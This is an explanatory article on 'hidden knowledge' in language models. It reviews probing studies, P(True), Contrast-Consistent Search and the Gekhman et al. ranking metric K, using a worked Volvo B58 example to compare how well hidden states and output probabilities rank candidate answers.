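# Facts that language models hold internally but fail to state

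## What does it mean for a model to know a fact it does not state?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Training adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its computations, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. In the process the network picks up facts, so it can name the capital of France without looking it up. It also gets many questions wrong, but a wrong answer does not necessarily show that the model lacks the fact. Since about 2022, researchers have reported cases in which a model answers wrongly while its internal activations, or the probabilities it assigns to other possible answers, favour the right answer. They call this latent or hidden knowledge. "Know" has no settled meaning for a language model, and much of the research consists of replacing the word with something measurable.

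The usual test of whether a model knows a fact is closed-book question answering, in which the model receives a question and no other material. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer introduced the term in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (2020). They trained versions of Google's T5 model to answer this way and found that larger versions scored higher. On one set of quiz questions, scores rose from 29.1% at 220 million parameters to 50.1% at 11 billion.

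In an open-book test, the model also receives a passage that contains the answer. *NanoKnow* (2026) tests several sizes of a small open model, nanochat, with and without passages from its own training data. Accuracy is much higher with the passage at every size, so the model often failed to answer from the question alone even though it had been trained on the relevant text. Either the parameters never retained the fact, or they retained it and the model failed to produce it. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) found that an earlier model, BART, had trouble both remembering details and answering questions about the details it had remembered.

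### From the question to the answer

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, and the dataset lists "Volvo Buses" as the correct answer. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

Software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, worked with two models of about 7 billion parameters, and each had 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. Every layer makes two additions to a token's vector. Attention brings in information from the tokens up to that point, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the result. In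 the notation of *From Directions to Cones* (2025), for the token at position $i$ and layer $l$:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The vector $x_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ at layer $l$. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that, after the last layer, a matrix converts the final hidden state into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. In sampling, a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less frequent.

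The probability of a whole answer $a$ to a question $q$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

A researcher can look for the fact in four places along this path: the hidden states, the probabilities $P(a \mid q)$ of candidate answers, the generated text, and the model's verdict on a proposed answer. To get the verdict, the researcher gives the model a new prompt that contains the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct. P(True) is the probability that the model replies "true". Gekhman and colleagues report these scores for the Volvo question. The last column comes from a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input.

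| Candidate answer | Correct? | $P(a \mid q)$ | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

The model gives "BMW" a probability of 0.761, so greedy decoding always produces that answer. Among 1,000 random samples, "Volvo" appeared at least once, but "Volvo Buses" never did. When the prompt includes "Volvo Buses" as a proposed answer, the model gives it a P(True) of 0.980, but it gives the wrong answer "BMW Group" the same score. Only the probe scores both correct answers above all four wrong ones, though the margin between "Volvo" (0.080) and "BMW Group" (0.065) is narrow. Gekhman and colleagues present this single question as an illustration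 of how far the readings can disagree, and it doesn't establish how often they do.

Researchers can also use the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into token scores to a hidden state from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites experiments in which the results of this method, or of a refined version of it, contained facts that the model had been instructed not to reveal. Some information in the hidden states apparently does not reach the final scores.

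### Why one wrong answer is weak evidence

How accurately a model answers can depend considerably on the wording of the prompt, even when its parameters stay the same. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) asked several models the same yes-no questions in about nine wordings per dataset. Accuracy varied between wordings with an average standard deviation of 6.9 percentage points.

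The decoding method also affects whether a model states the right answer. Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 difficult questions. Greedy decoding gave the right answer 21.2% of the time on average, and a single random sample 13.3%. Taking the most frequent of 1,000 samples gave 22.0%, and taking the sample with the highest $P(a \mid q)$ gave 22.3%. Greedy decoding scored lower than this last method because it picks the most probable token at each step, which can miss the most probable complete answer.

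Azaria and Mitchell give an example of how this goes wrong. A sentence that begins "Pluto is the" may plausibly continue with "smallest", since Pluto used to be the smallest planet. After that word it is hard to finish the sentence truthfully, and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 completed it by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, when it is the second largest. They also point out that a true statement may have many phrasings that split the probability, so a single false phrasing can be more likely than any one of the true ones.

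Automatic marking can also count correct answers as wrong. Roberts and colleagues reviewed 150 answers that an automatic comparison with the gold answers had marked wrong, and found that only 62% were actually wrong. Twenty differed from the gold answer only in phrasing, such as an actress's full name instead of her stage name. Another 20 were correct but missing from the dataset, and 17 were answers to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or the article behind them.

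Even when an answer is correctly marked wrong, the cause of the error is still unknown. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the search for the cause back to the training data, which is possible because it uses OLMo 2, a family of models with a public training corpus. If the fact never occurred in the corpus, a wrong answer is expected. If it did occur, the parameters may have lost it, or the hidden states may still carry it. Telling these two cases apart requires examining the model's internals.

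### How a probe reads a hidden state

The standard instrument for that is the probing classifier, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes as a classifier that learns to predict some property from a model's representations. Here the property is whether an answer is correct. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

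$$p(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta^{\top} h + b)$$

The weights $\theta$ and the constant $b$ are all that the training of the probe changes. The language model itself stays as it was.

Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly under greedy decoding. Each correct answer served as a positive example. For the negative example, they sampled more answers to the same question at a high temperature and picked one of the wrong ones. They ran each question and answer through the model, recorded the hidden state, and used logistic regression to fit a probe that separated correct answers from wrong ones. They did this for every layer and kept the layer that performed best on a separate set of about 200 questions. They tested the probe on a third set of questions, so it could not simply memorise the answers.

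The probe is preferably trained on questions that the model already gets right. If the model had no information about an answer, its hidden state would contain nothing about correctness, and the probe might learn something else from the example. The probe might learn something else even from questions the model gets right, which is a serious objection to the method and needs separate treatment.

### Decodable, ranked first, stated

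Three different claims tend to hide behind the sentence "the model knows the answer".

In one sense, a model knows a fact if the fact is decodable, meaning that a trained probe can read it from the hidden states. Decodability shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it when it answers. Ye and colleagues therefore describe their path from training data to output as a way of organising the analysis, and do not claim to have validated it as a causal chain.

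A stronger claim is that the model ranks the right answer first: some score, computed for every candidate answer to the same question, is highest for a correct one. This only makes sense once one names the score. By $P(a \mid q)$ Gemma ranks "BMW" first, and by the probe it ranks "Volvo Buses" first. (Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge through this kind of comparison, as a better ordering of answers by a score that can use hidden states than by any score from output probabilities alone.)

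The simplest claim is that the model states the fact in the text it generates. A model can do this even when it gives another answer a higher probability. If "Volvo" has a probability of 0.012, it should appear about 12 times in 1,000 samples, and a user who got one of those samples would credit the model with knowing the fact, even though its output probabilities strongly favor other answers.

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) compare the answer that can be decoded from a model's hidden states with the answer the model gives. They train two linear probes on the same hidden states, one to predict the correct option and one to predict the option the model will choose. Both probes work, and they often predict different options. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, Qwen 2.5 7B chose the correct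 option 58.8% of the time, and the probe for the correct option did 21.3 points better. For Llama 3.1 8B the difference was 19.6 points. On most of their benchmarks of ordinary knowledge, such as school science, the difference was close to zero. These tests are all multiple choice, so the model only has to select the right answer, which is a different task from recalling "Volvo Buses" without any options to choose from.

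### The work of 2022 and 2023

The first of the early studies, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), examined only model outputs. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced P(True), described above, and tested it on models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They let a model answer a question, then showed it its own answer and asked whether it was true. When the largest model gave an answer a P(True) above one half, that answer was far more likely to be correct than its answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues took this as a sign that the ability to check answers improves faster than the ability to produce them. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, P(True) was typically near 50% and matched the real rate of correct answers poorly.

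Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before seeing any answer, whether they would get a question right. On trivia questions, the predictions separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUC of 0.864 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On a story-completion task outside the training, the AUC was only 0.606. They note that such a predictor may learn how hard a question is in general rather than what this particular model has stored.

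Burns and colleagues turned to the hidden states, and tried to do without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), turns each yes-no question into two statements, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "no". One of the two must be true. CCS then looks for a linear probe that minimises

$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one. The second pushes one of them towards zero, because a probe that answered 0.5 to everything would otherwise score perfectly. Across five models and ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers corrected for bias towards "yes" or "no". A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The result for one model, UnifiedQA, is more suggestive. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the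 prompt, the model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS did not fall (82.1% before, 83.8% after).

This is limited evidence about stored facts, for two reasons. First, features other than truth could satisfy the formula. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) repeats the warning that the most prominent feature left after the method's preparatory steps may not be knowledge. Second, many of the ten datasets involve tasks such as judging the sentiment of a film review, where the answer is in the supplied text and the model has little to recall.

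Azaria and Mitchell came closer to testing factual recall. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, and trained a small non-linear classifier on a model's hidden states as it read them. Tested on topics left out of its training, the classifier was right 71% of the time with Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking OPT directly did hardly better than guessing. On 245 sentences that OPT had written itself, the best result was 64%, or 71% after they adjusted the threshold for "true". Later work found the classifier more brittle than these figures suggest. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that classifiers trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones.

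Even if the classifier had been robust, it would not have shown whether the model knew a fact it did not state. Azaria and Mitchell made most of their false statements by swapping in a value from another row of a table, for example by giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. A model can reject that statement without knowing that hydrogen's atomic number is 1. The Llama 2 classifier was right 69% of the time on chemical elements. If it erred equally often on true and false statements, and were tested on hydrogen with all 118 atomic numbers, it would accept about 36 wrong ones and might well reject the right one.

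Gekhman and colleagues add that success on single statements may come from a representation of uncertainty. A hidden state could encode that a statement is unfamiliar or doubtful, and a classifier could use this to separate true statements from false ones fairly well, even if the model does not hold the correct value anywhere. A probe can also misjudge a single statement while ranking the correct answer first. In the Volvo example, the probe scored the gold answer, "Volvo Buses", above every other candidate, but the score was only 0.465, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have labelled it false.

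## How is hidden knowledge defined and measured?

Gekhman and colleagues avoid the weakness of single statements by comparing all the plausible answers to the same question. If a hidden state encodes only uncertainty about the Volvo B58, that uncertainty may lower the score of "BMW", but it doesn't explain why "Volvo Buses" would score above "BMW", "Stellantis" and every other candidate. A score that ranks the correct answers highest on many questions is better evidence that the model holds the facts.

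### Counting pairs of answers

The framework treats a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as (Volvo B58, manufacturer, Volvo Buses). The subject $s$ and the relation $r$ determine a set of questions $Q(s,r)$ that ask for the object $o$ in different ways. The questions share a set of plausible answers $\tilde{A}(o)$, here the names of companies, and a subset $A(o)$ of correct ones. The subset often has more than one member because a correct answer can be phrased in several ways. The set $\Omega$ contains every pair of a correct answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde{a}$.

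A scoring function $S$ assigns a number to each answer. For one question, $K_q$ is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher number:

$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{I}\big(S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. $K$ is the average of $K_q$ over all phrasings of the question, and $K^*$ is a stricter version that counts only complete success:

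$$K(S) = \frac{1}{|Q(s,r)|} \sum_{q \in Q(s,r)} K_q(S), \qquad K^*(S) = \mathbb{I}\big(K(S) = 1\big)$$

A scoring method that ranks answers at random has a $K$ of about 0.5. One that gives every answer the same score has a $K$ of 0, because the inequality is strict, so ties don't count.

The full definition also sets $K_q$ to 0 if any implausible string scores as high as a plausible answer. Without this condition, a score could do well on the pairs, which contain only plausible answers, and still rank gibberish above plausible answers. Nobody can check every possible string, but Gekhman and colleagues expect reasonable scores to meet the condition and suggest a small challenge set as a test. Read literally, the condition might well rule out $P(a \mid q)$, because Gemma gives "Volvo Buses" a probability near zero and some strings that name no company are probably more likely.

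Hidden knowledge is then a difference between two averages over a dataset of $n$ facts. Let $T$ be an internal scoring function, which may use hidden states, and $\mathcal{S}^E$ the set of external ones, which may use only output probabilities. The evidence for hidden knowledge is that

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_i(T) \; > \; \max_{S \in \mathcal{S}^E} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_i(S) \; + \; \Delta$$

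The margin $\Delta$ keeps small accidental differences from counting as hidden knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues set it with a significance test instead of a fixed number. For each model and relation, they shuffled the test questions, split them into 50 groups, and computed the average $K$ of the internal score and of the best external score in each group. A paired t-test on the 50 differences had to give a p-value below 0.05. All twelve combinations of three models and four relations passed. The test accounts for chance in the selection of questions, but it does not cover external scores that nobody tried.

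### From a database to graded answers

The questions come from EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions made by applying templates to triplets from the public database Wikidata. Gekhman and colleagues sorted 24 of its relations by two criteria. The answer should be hard to guess, which rules out capitals (there are only about 200) and professions (a few are very common). It should also be unambiguous, which rules out "Where is X located?", since a city, a country and a street address could all be right. Five relations met both criteria. Gekhman and colleagues dropped the relation for a person's child because it overlaps with the one for spouse, and kept spouse, manufacturer, record label and author.

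They removed duplicates, questions with more than one gold answer, and questions that contain the gold answer. The Volvo question passed the last filter because it contains "Volvo" but not the full gold answer, "Volvo Buses", even though "Volvo" was later also counted as correct. They then drew 500 of the remaining questions for each relation and reserved a tenth for choosing the probe's layer. Some questions were lost in grading, which left between 1,683 and 1,770 test questions for each model.

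The models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model answered every question once by greedy decoding and 1,000 times by sampling at temperature 1. The distinct answers served as an estimate of $\tilde{A}(o)$. This method produces difficult wrong answers such as "BMW", which a random list of companies might not have included. Gekhman and colleagues point out that if the only candidates had been "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four scores would have agreed.

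When the gold answer was missing from the samples, as it was for 64% of questions on average, the researchers added it by hand. Some of these questions had another correct phrasing among the samples, but the rest had no correct answer among them and so no pairs. Without the added answer, those questions would have received a $K$ of 0 by convention, whatever the hidden states contained.

Gekhman and colleagues then used a second model, Qwen2.5 14B, to grade every answer that did not exactly match the gold answer. This model is larger than any of the three test models and belongs to a different family. For the spouse questions, they prompted it to check, in order, that the gold answer was a person and that the proposed answer was a person, then to decide whether the two were the same person, and finally to recheck that decision. If the last check failed, the researchers discarded the whole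 question, because removing a single answer would have distorted the set of candidates.

To test the grader, the researchers checked 1,080 of its verdicts themselves. They estimate its accuracy at above 99% for every relation. But wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1, so a grader that rejected everything would have been about 98% accurate. Precision, the share of accepted answers that were actually correct, is more informative. It was an estimated 90.8% for manufacturers and 94% to 100% for the other relations. The researchers found no correct answer that the grader had rejected, whereas exact matching would have missed between 60% and 81% of them.

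Grading mistakes affect $K^*$ more than $K$. If the grader wrongly accepts one answer and the probe correctly ranks it low, $K^*$ falls from 1 to 0, while $K$ loses only the pairs that involve that answer. Gekhman and colleagues therefore use $K$ as their main measure.

### The three external scores

The first external score is $P(a \mid q)$. Every additional token multiplies it by a number below one, so long answers are at a disadvantage. The second score corrects for length by taking the geometric mean of the $n$ token probabilities:

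$$P_{\text{norm}}(a \mid q) = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}) \right)^{1/n}$$

Both scores can be computed for an answer the model never produced. The researchers append the answer to the question, run the text through the model as if the model had written it, and record the probabilities. They scored "Volvo Buses" this way, although it never appeared in a sample.

For P(True), the model has to reply with "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect, and the score is the probability of "A" when only these two letters are in play. With $z_A$ and $z_B$ for their logits,

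$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}} = \sigma(z_A - z_B)$$

Gekhman and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence as a number, on several scales. These numbers performed poorly, and the researchers left them out of the comparison.

### How the probe gets its training examples

The linear probe described above produces the internal score. It was trained on 2,000 questions, 500 from each relation, with wrong answers taken from 200 extra samples per question at temperature 2. A single probe covers all four relations because separate probes led to similar conclusions. Training on 1,000 questions gave almost the same performance, so more data of this kind would probably not have helped much.

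Gekhman and colleagues train a probe on questions that the model already answers correctly, a method they call knowledge-aware probing. They chose it to avoid two faults they suspected in earlier methods. Some researchers, including Azaria and Mitchell, pair the gold answer with an invented one. A model usually gives invented answers a low probability, so the probe might learn to recognise improbable text instead of wrong answers. Other researchers label the answers that the model generates. Most of the correct answers then come from questions the model knows, and most of the wrong ones from questions it doesn't know. The probe might therefore learn to tell known questions from unknown ones, which wouldn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

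Taking the right and the wrong answer from the same known question removes the second fault, but the first may persist in a weaker form. The correct example is always the greedy answer and the wrong one is sampled at a high temperature, so the correct example will usually be the more probable of the two. However, a probe that had learned only probability would rank answers roughly as $P(a \mid q)$ does, whereas the trained probe ranks "BMW" fifth out of six for the Volvo question, despite its probability of 0.761. Gekhman and colleagues state that they did not test whether either fault occurs in practice. They also note that a correct greedy answer is only a sign that the model knows a fact, so they claim only that the model *mostly* knows the answers to the training questions.

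The probe must also not learn the test facts from its training data. The researchers therefore removed every training question that also appeared in the test set. For the spouse relation, they also made sure that no subject in one set was an answer in the other, because a training question about one spouse would reveal the answer to a test question about the other.

They then checked whether the training facts could still help with the test questions. They trained classifiers on the same questions and answers but without the model's hidden states. Some classifiers received word counts weighted by rarity, and others the average of the vectors that the model looks up for each token before the first layer. These classifiers got 95.6% to 99.9% of the training examples right, but only 49.1% to 50.9% of the test examples, where guessing would give 50%. A linear probe on hidden states reached 64.0%.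 The researchers ran this check on Qwen3-32B, a larger model than the three in the main study. The results make it unlikely that the probe succeeded because of leaked facts, though the hidden states could still contain something correlated with the fact rather than the fact itself.

### The Volvo question, pair by pair

The Volvo question has two correct and four wrong candidate answers, which make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. For each pair, the table shows whether each score is higher for the correct answer.

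| Correct answer | Wrong answer | $P(a \mid q)$ | $P_{\text{norm}}(a \mid q)$ | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo | BMW | no | no | no | yes |
| Volvo | BMW Group | yes | no | no | yes |
| Volvo | Stellantis | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Volvo | BMW engines | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Volvo Buses | BMW | no | no | yes | yes |
| Volvo Buses | BMW Group | no | no | tie | yes |
| Volvo Buses | Stellantis | no | no | yes | yes |
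| Volvo Buses | BMW engines | no | no | yes | yes |
| **$K$** | | **3/8 = 0.375** | **2/8 = 0.25** | **5/8 = 0.625** | **8/8 = 1** |

By $P(a \mid q)$, "Volvo" beats everything except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" beats nothing. Correcting for length makes the result slightly worse, because it lifts "BMW Group" from 0.001 to 0.114, just above "Volvo" at 0.110. (These values fit two tokens for "Volvo" and three for "BMW Group", presumably with a token that marks the end of the answer.)

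P(True) does much better with "Volvo Buses", which it ranks above three of the four wrong answers. It ties "Volvo Buses" with the fourth, "BMW Group", which counts as a failure. It also ranks "Volvo" slightly below "BMW". Only the probe has a $K^*$ of 1.

The table also shows the effect of adding the gold answer, "Volvo Buses", by hand. Without it, there would be only the first four pairs, and $P(a \mid q)$ would have a $K$ of 0.75 instead of 0.375. $K$ falls because a correct answer that never appears in 1,000 samples nearly always has a low $P(a \mid q)$ and therefore ranks badly. The addition raises the $K$ of P(True) from 0.5 to 0.625 and leaves the probe's at 1. Over the whole dataset, adding gold answers raised the average $K$ even for $P(a \mid q)$, mostly because questions without any correct sample no longer counted as 0. On the added answers, however, $P(a \mid q)$ is a weak baseline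 for judging the probe, and P(True) is a stronger one.

### How $K$ differs from an ordinary AUC

Studies of probes more often report an AUC, the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. For a single question, this equals $K_q$ except that a tie counts as half a success. But researchers usually pool the answers to all questions first, so the AUC also compares correct answers to one question with wrong answers to another. A score can do well on these comparisons without telling apart any two answers to the same question.

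Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, give a simple example. Suppose a model answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. A confidence score assigns 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. The score is perfectly calibrated, because answers scored 0.95 are right 95% of the time and answers scored 0.05 are right 5% of the time. If half the answers belong to easy questions, its pooled AUC is also 0.95. But all answers to the same question get the same score, so every pair is a tie and $K$ is 0.

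A better-calibrated confidence score can be worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared four confidence scores on nine models and four datasets, most of them tests of mathematics and reasoning. The best-calibrated score came from asking the model to rate its own answer as 0 or 1, but it favoured a right answer over a wrong one to the same question only 52.2% of the time. P(True) was less well calibrated but favoured the right answer 62.3% of the time.

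Their measure, Within-Question Discrimination, is close to $K$ but weights questions differently. It pools the pairs from all questions, so a question with 15 right and 15 wrong answers contributes 225 pairs, and one with a single right answer among 30 contributes 29. The first question therefore has almost eight times the influence of the second. $K$ gives both the same weight, which is preferable for research on hidden knowledge because the questions of most interest have few correct answers.

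Some probes cannot have a meaningful $K$. The probe in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) takes the hidden state at the end of the question, before any answer, so it gives only one number per question. That number may help predict whether the model will answer correctly, but it cannot rank the answers. Ye and colleagues use a probe that does take the answer into account, and they train it on one right and one wrong answer per question, much as Gekhman and colleagues do. They use an AUC only to select the layer, and they report the average probe score of the correct answers. For the Volvo question that average would be 0.27, which would suggest that the model doesn't know the answer, although the probe ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. A probe that gave 0.8 to all answers, right or wrong, would average 0.8 but have a $K$ of 0. Readers therefore can't directly compare Ye and colleagues'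 numbers with Gekhman and colleagues', even though both come from linear probes trained on similar examples.

$K$ also differs from accuracy, because a model whose top answer is wrong can score higher than one whose top answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues imagine two models that rank the same two correct answers (c1, c2) and three wrong ones (w1, w2, w3). The first model ranks them c1, w1, w2, w3, c2, and the second ranks them w1, c1, c2, w2, w3. If each model gives its top answer, only the first is right. Yet of the six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, the first model orders three correctly and the second orders four. (They print these values as 3/10 and 4/10, but two correct and three wrong answers make six pairs.) They defend this choice of measure by arguing that a model may have to check other people's answers, and should then recognise every valid phrasing.

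For a few questions, a model ignored the instruction to answer briefly, and the samples contained many variants of one correct answer with different remarks attached. Each variant counted as a separate candidate. Gekhman and colleagues confirmed that removing these cases did not affect their findings.

### Is the comparison between probe and outputs fair?

The probe has an advantage because the researchers fitted its weights to 2,000 correct answers and 2,000 wrong ones, while the external scores have no fitted weights. A closer comparison would be a small classifier trained on the same 4,000 examples to combine $P(a \mid q)$, $P_{\text{norm}}(a \mid q)$, P(True) and perhaps answer length. It would still use only outputs, and it might rank answers better than any of the three scores alone. Without such a control, some of the difference in $K$ could come from training with labels rather than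 from access to the model's internal states.

A misplaced threshold between "yes" and "no", however, cannot make the comparison unfair to P(True). *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) attributes much of the apparent advantage of probes in its own test to such a threshold. The models ranked the candidates well but said either "yes" or "no" far too often, so their verdicts looked worse than their ranking. A shift of this kind changes $z_A - z_B$ by the same amount for every answer, so it affects neither the order nor $K$, which depends only on the order. The same paper found that the ranking barely changed across 90 prompt configurations, which suggests that a single wording for P(True) may be good enough. But it tested controlled problems with exact labels, and results could differ for questions about obscure spouses and record labels.

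The definition also requires the probe to beat *every* external score, and the three scores used are a small sample of the possibilities. Gekhman and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, since a better internal score than a linear probe may exist. The probe does give a lower bound on the internal side, but the best of the three external scores is also only a lower bound on what someone could get from the output probabilities. The measured gap is the difference between these two lower bounds, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

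The word "every" raises a deeper difficulty. The vocabulary has far more tokens than the final hidden state has entries, so one could in principle recover that hidden state from the complete list of output probabilities and train a probe on it. Under the definition, this would be an external score, even though it is effectively a probe on hidden states. This matters in practice because a probe on the final hidden state would do nearly as well as the one Gekhman and colleagues used. They found that the $K$ of their probe levels off about a third of the way through the network and falls only slightly in the last layers. The definition therefore makes practical sense only if "external" means some simple reading of the probabilities, such as the three scores, and how simple it has to be is a matter of judgement.

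Finally, the definition averages over all the questions in $Q(s,r)$, but Gekhman and colleagues used only the original question from the dataset, because each further phrasing would have meant generating, grading and scoring another 1,000 samples. They therefore measured the model's knowledge of an answer to one particular question. This could matter a great deal for the Volvo B58, because the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" leaves open whether B58 is a bus or an engine. Including the word "bus" might have moved "Volvo Buses" up in all three external scores. It might also have changed the hidden states, so it is hard to tell which way the single phrasing biases the comparison. The researchers also did not tune the instructions around the question, and they concede that a more careful prompt could have improved the models' answers considerably.

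## How large is the gap between hidden states and answers?

The probe beat all three external scores on both $K$ and $K^*$, for every model and every relation. Gekhman and colleagues report an average lead in $K$ of 40% over the best external score, but the lead varied widely by model. It was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. If the 40% is a plain mean of the three models, the lead for Mistral 7B was about 49%.

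### What a lead of 40% amounts to

All these percentages are relative. If $T$ is the probe and $S$ the best external score, the gap is

$$g = \frac{K(T) - K(S)}{K(S)}$$

The gap is relative, so a rise in $K$ from 0.50 to 0.70 and a rise from 0.25 to 0.35 are both gaps of 40%. In the second case, the probe orders only ten more pairs in every hundred correctly, and both scores do worse than a random ranking, whose $K$ is about 0.5. Because $K$ cannot exceed 1, a relative gap of $g$ corresponds to an absolute difference of at most $g/(1+g)$, which is 0.29 for the 40% average, 0.36 for Gemma and 0.12 for Llama. On the Volvo question, P(True) has a $K$ of 0.625 and the probe has a $K$ of 1, so the gap is 60%, and it comes from three pairs of answers.

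$K$ can also rise without the top answer becoming correct, so the 40% gap does not mean that the hidden states hold 40% more facts than the outputs. Suppose a question has one correct answer and 245 wrong ones. If one score ranks the correct answer 200th and another ranks it third, $K$ is 0.19 for the first score and 0.99 for the second, but both scores rank a wrong answer first.

The choice of questions also affects the percentage. Gekhman and colleagues left out about 8% of the questions because every sampled answer was correct, so there was nothing to compare. They mention that they could have given these questions a $K$ of 1 instead. With external and internal averages of 0.50 and 0.70 on the remaining questions, that would have raised the averages to 0.54 and 0.72 and cut the gap from 40% to 34%.

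P(True) was the best external score in all twelve combinations, and it is why Llama's gap is small. For Llama, the probe's lead over the other two scores, which measure how likely the model is to generate an answer, is considerably larger. With a gap of 14%, Llama's $K$ under P(True) is about 88% of its $K$ under the probe. So most of the ordering that the probe recovers from Llama's hidden states is also available from its outputs, if someone shows the model each candidate answer and asks whether it is correct. Comparing the probe with generation probabilities alone would have given a figure much larger than 40%.

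Gekhman and colleagues suggest that differences in training data, training methods or architecture may explain why the models vary so much. Three models are too few to show which of these factors are responsible. They are also too few to treat 40% as typical of language models, since at most one of the three, Mistral, is close to that figure.

### Right answers that never appear in 1,000 samples

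The most surprising cases are questions that a model never answers correctly. On average, none of the 1,000 samples was correct for about 56% of the questions. This is unremarkable if the model lacks the fact, but for at least 8.3% of all questions, the model never sampled the gold answer and the probe still ranked it first once the researchers had added it to the candidates by hand.

Gekhman and colleagues then applied a stricter test, counting only questions where no phrasing of the correct answer appeared among the samples, the gold answer had a $P(a \mid q)$ below 0.01, and the probe ranked the gold answer above every wrong answer, so that $K^*$ was 1. On average, 7.2% of questions met all three conditions, or about 125 per model.

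The second condition adds almost nothing to the first, because an answer with a probability of 0.01 has only about one chance in 23,000 of being absent from 1,000 samples. If an answer never appears in 1,000 samples, that suggests a probability below roughly 0.003, because an answer at that level would still be missing 5% of the time. Some of these answers might therefore turn up in 10,000 samples. But the returns from further sampling diminish quickly. On questions about authors, the last 200 of Mistral's 1,000 samples added only 0.003 to the total probability of the answers found.

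Among the questions without a single correct sample, the probe ranked the gold answer first in about one case in eight (7.2% out of 55.7%). For the rest, it ranked at least one wrong answer higher. So for most of the questions that a model never gets right, the probe provides no evidence that the model has stored the complete answer.

Could one in eight be luck? If a question has $m$ distinct wrong answers and the gold answer is the only correct one, a random ranking puts the gold answer first with probability

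$$\frac{1}{m+1}$$

The counts for the spouse questions allow a rough estimate of $m$. Across the three models, the grader rejected 311,324 distinct answers to these questions. That is about 220 per question and model if the count includes the questions reserved for choosing the probe's layer, and 245 if it doesn't. A random ranking would succeed in about 0.4% to 0.5% of the questions without a correct sample, or 0.25% of all questions. The observed 7.2% is nearly thirty times as high.

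This comparison makes the probe look better than it should, because the average of $1/(m+1)$ over many questions can be much larger than its value at the average $m$. A random ranking has a 20% chance of success on a question with only four wrong answers, like the Volvo question. If half the questions had four wrong answers and half had 436, the average would still be 220, but a random ranking would succeed about 10% of the time, which is close to one in eight.

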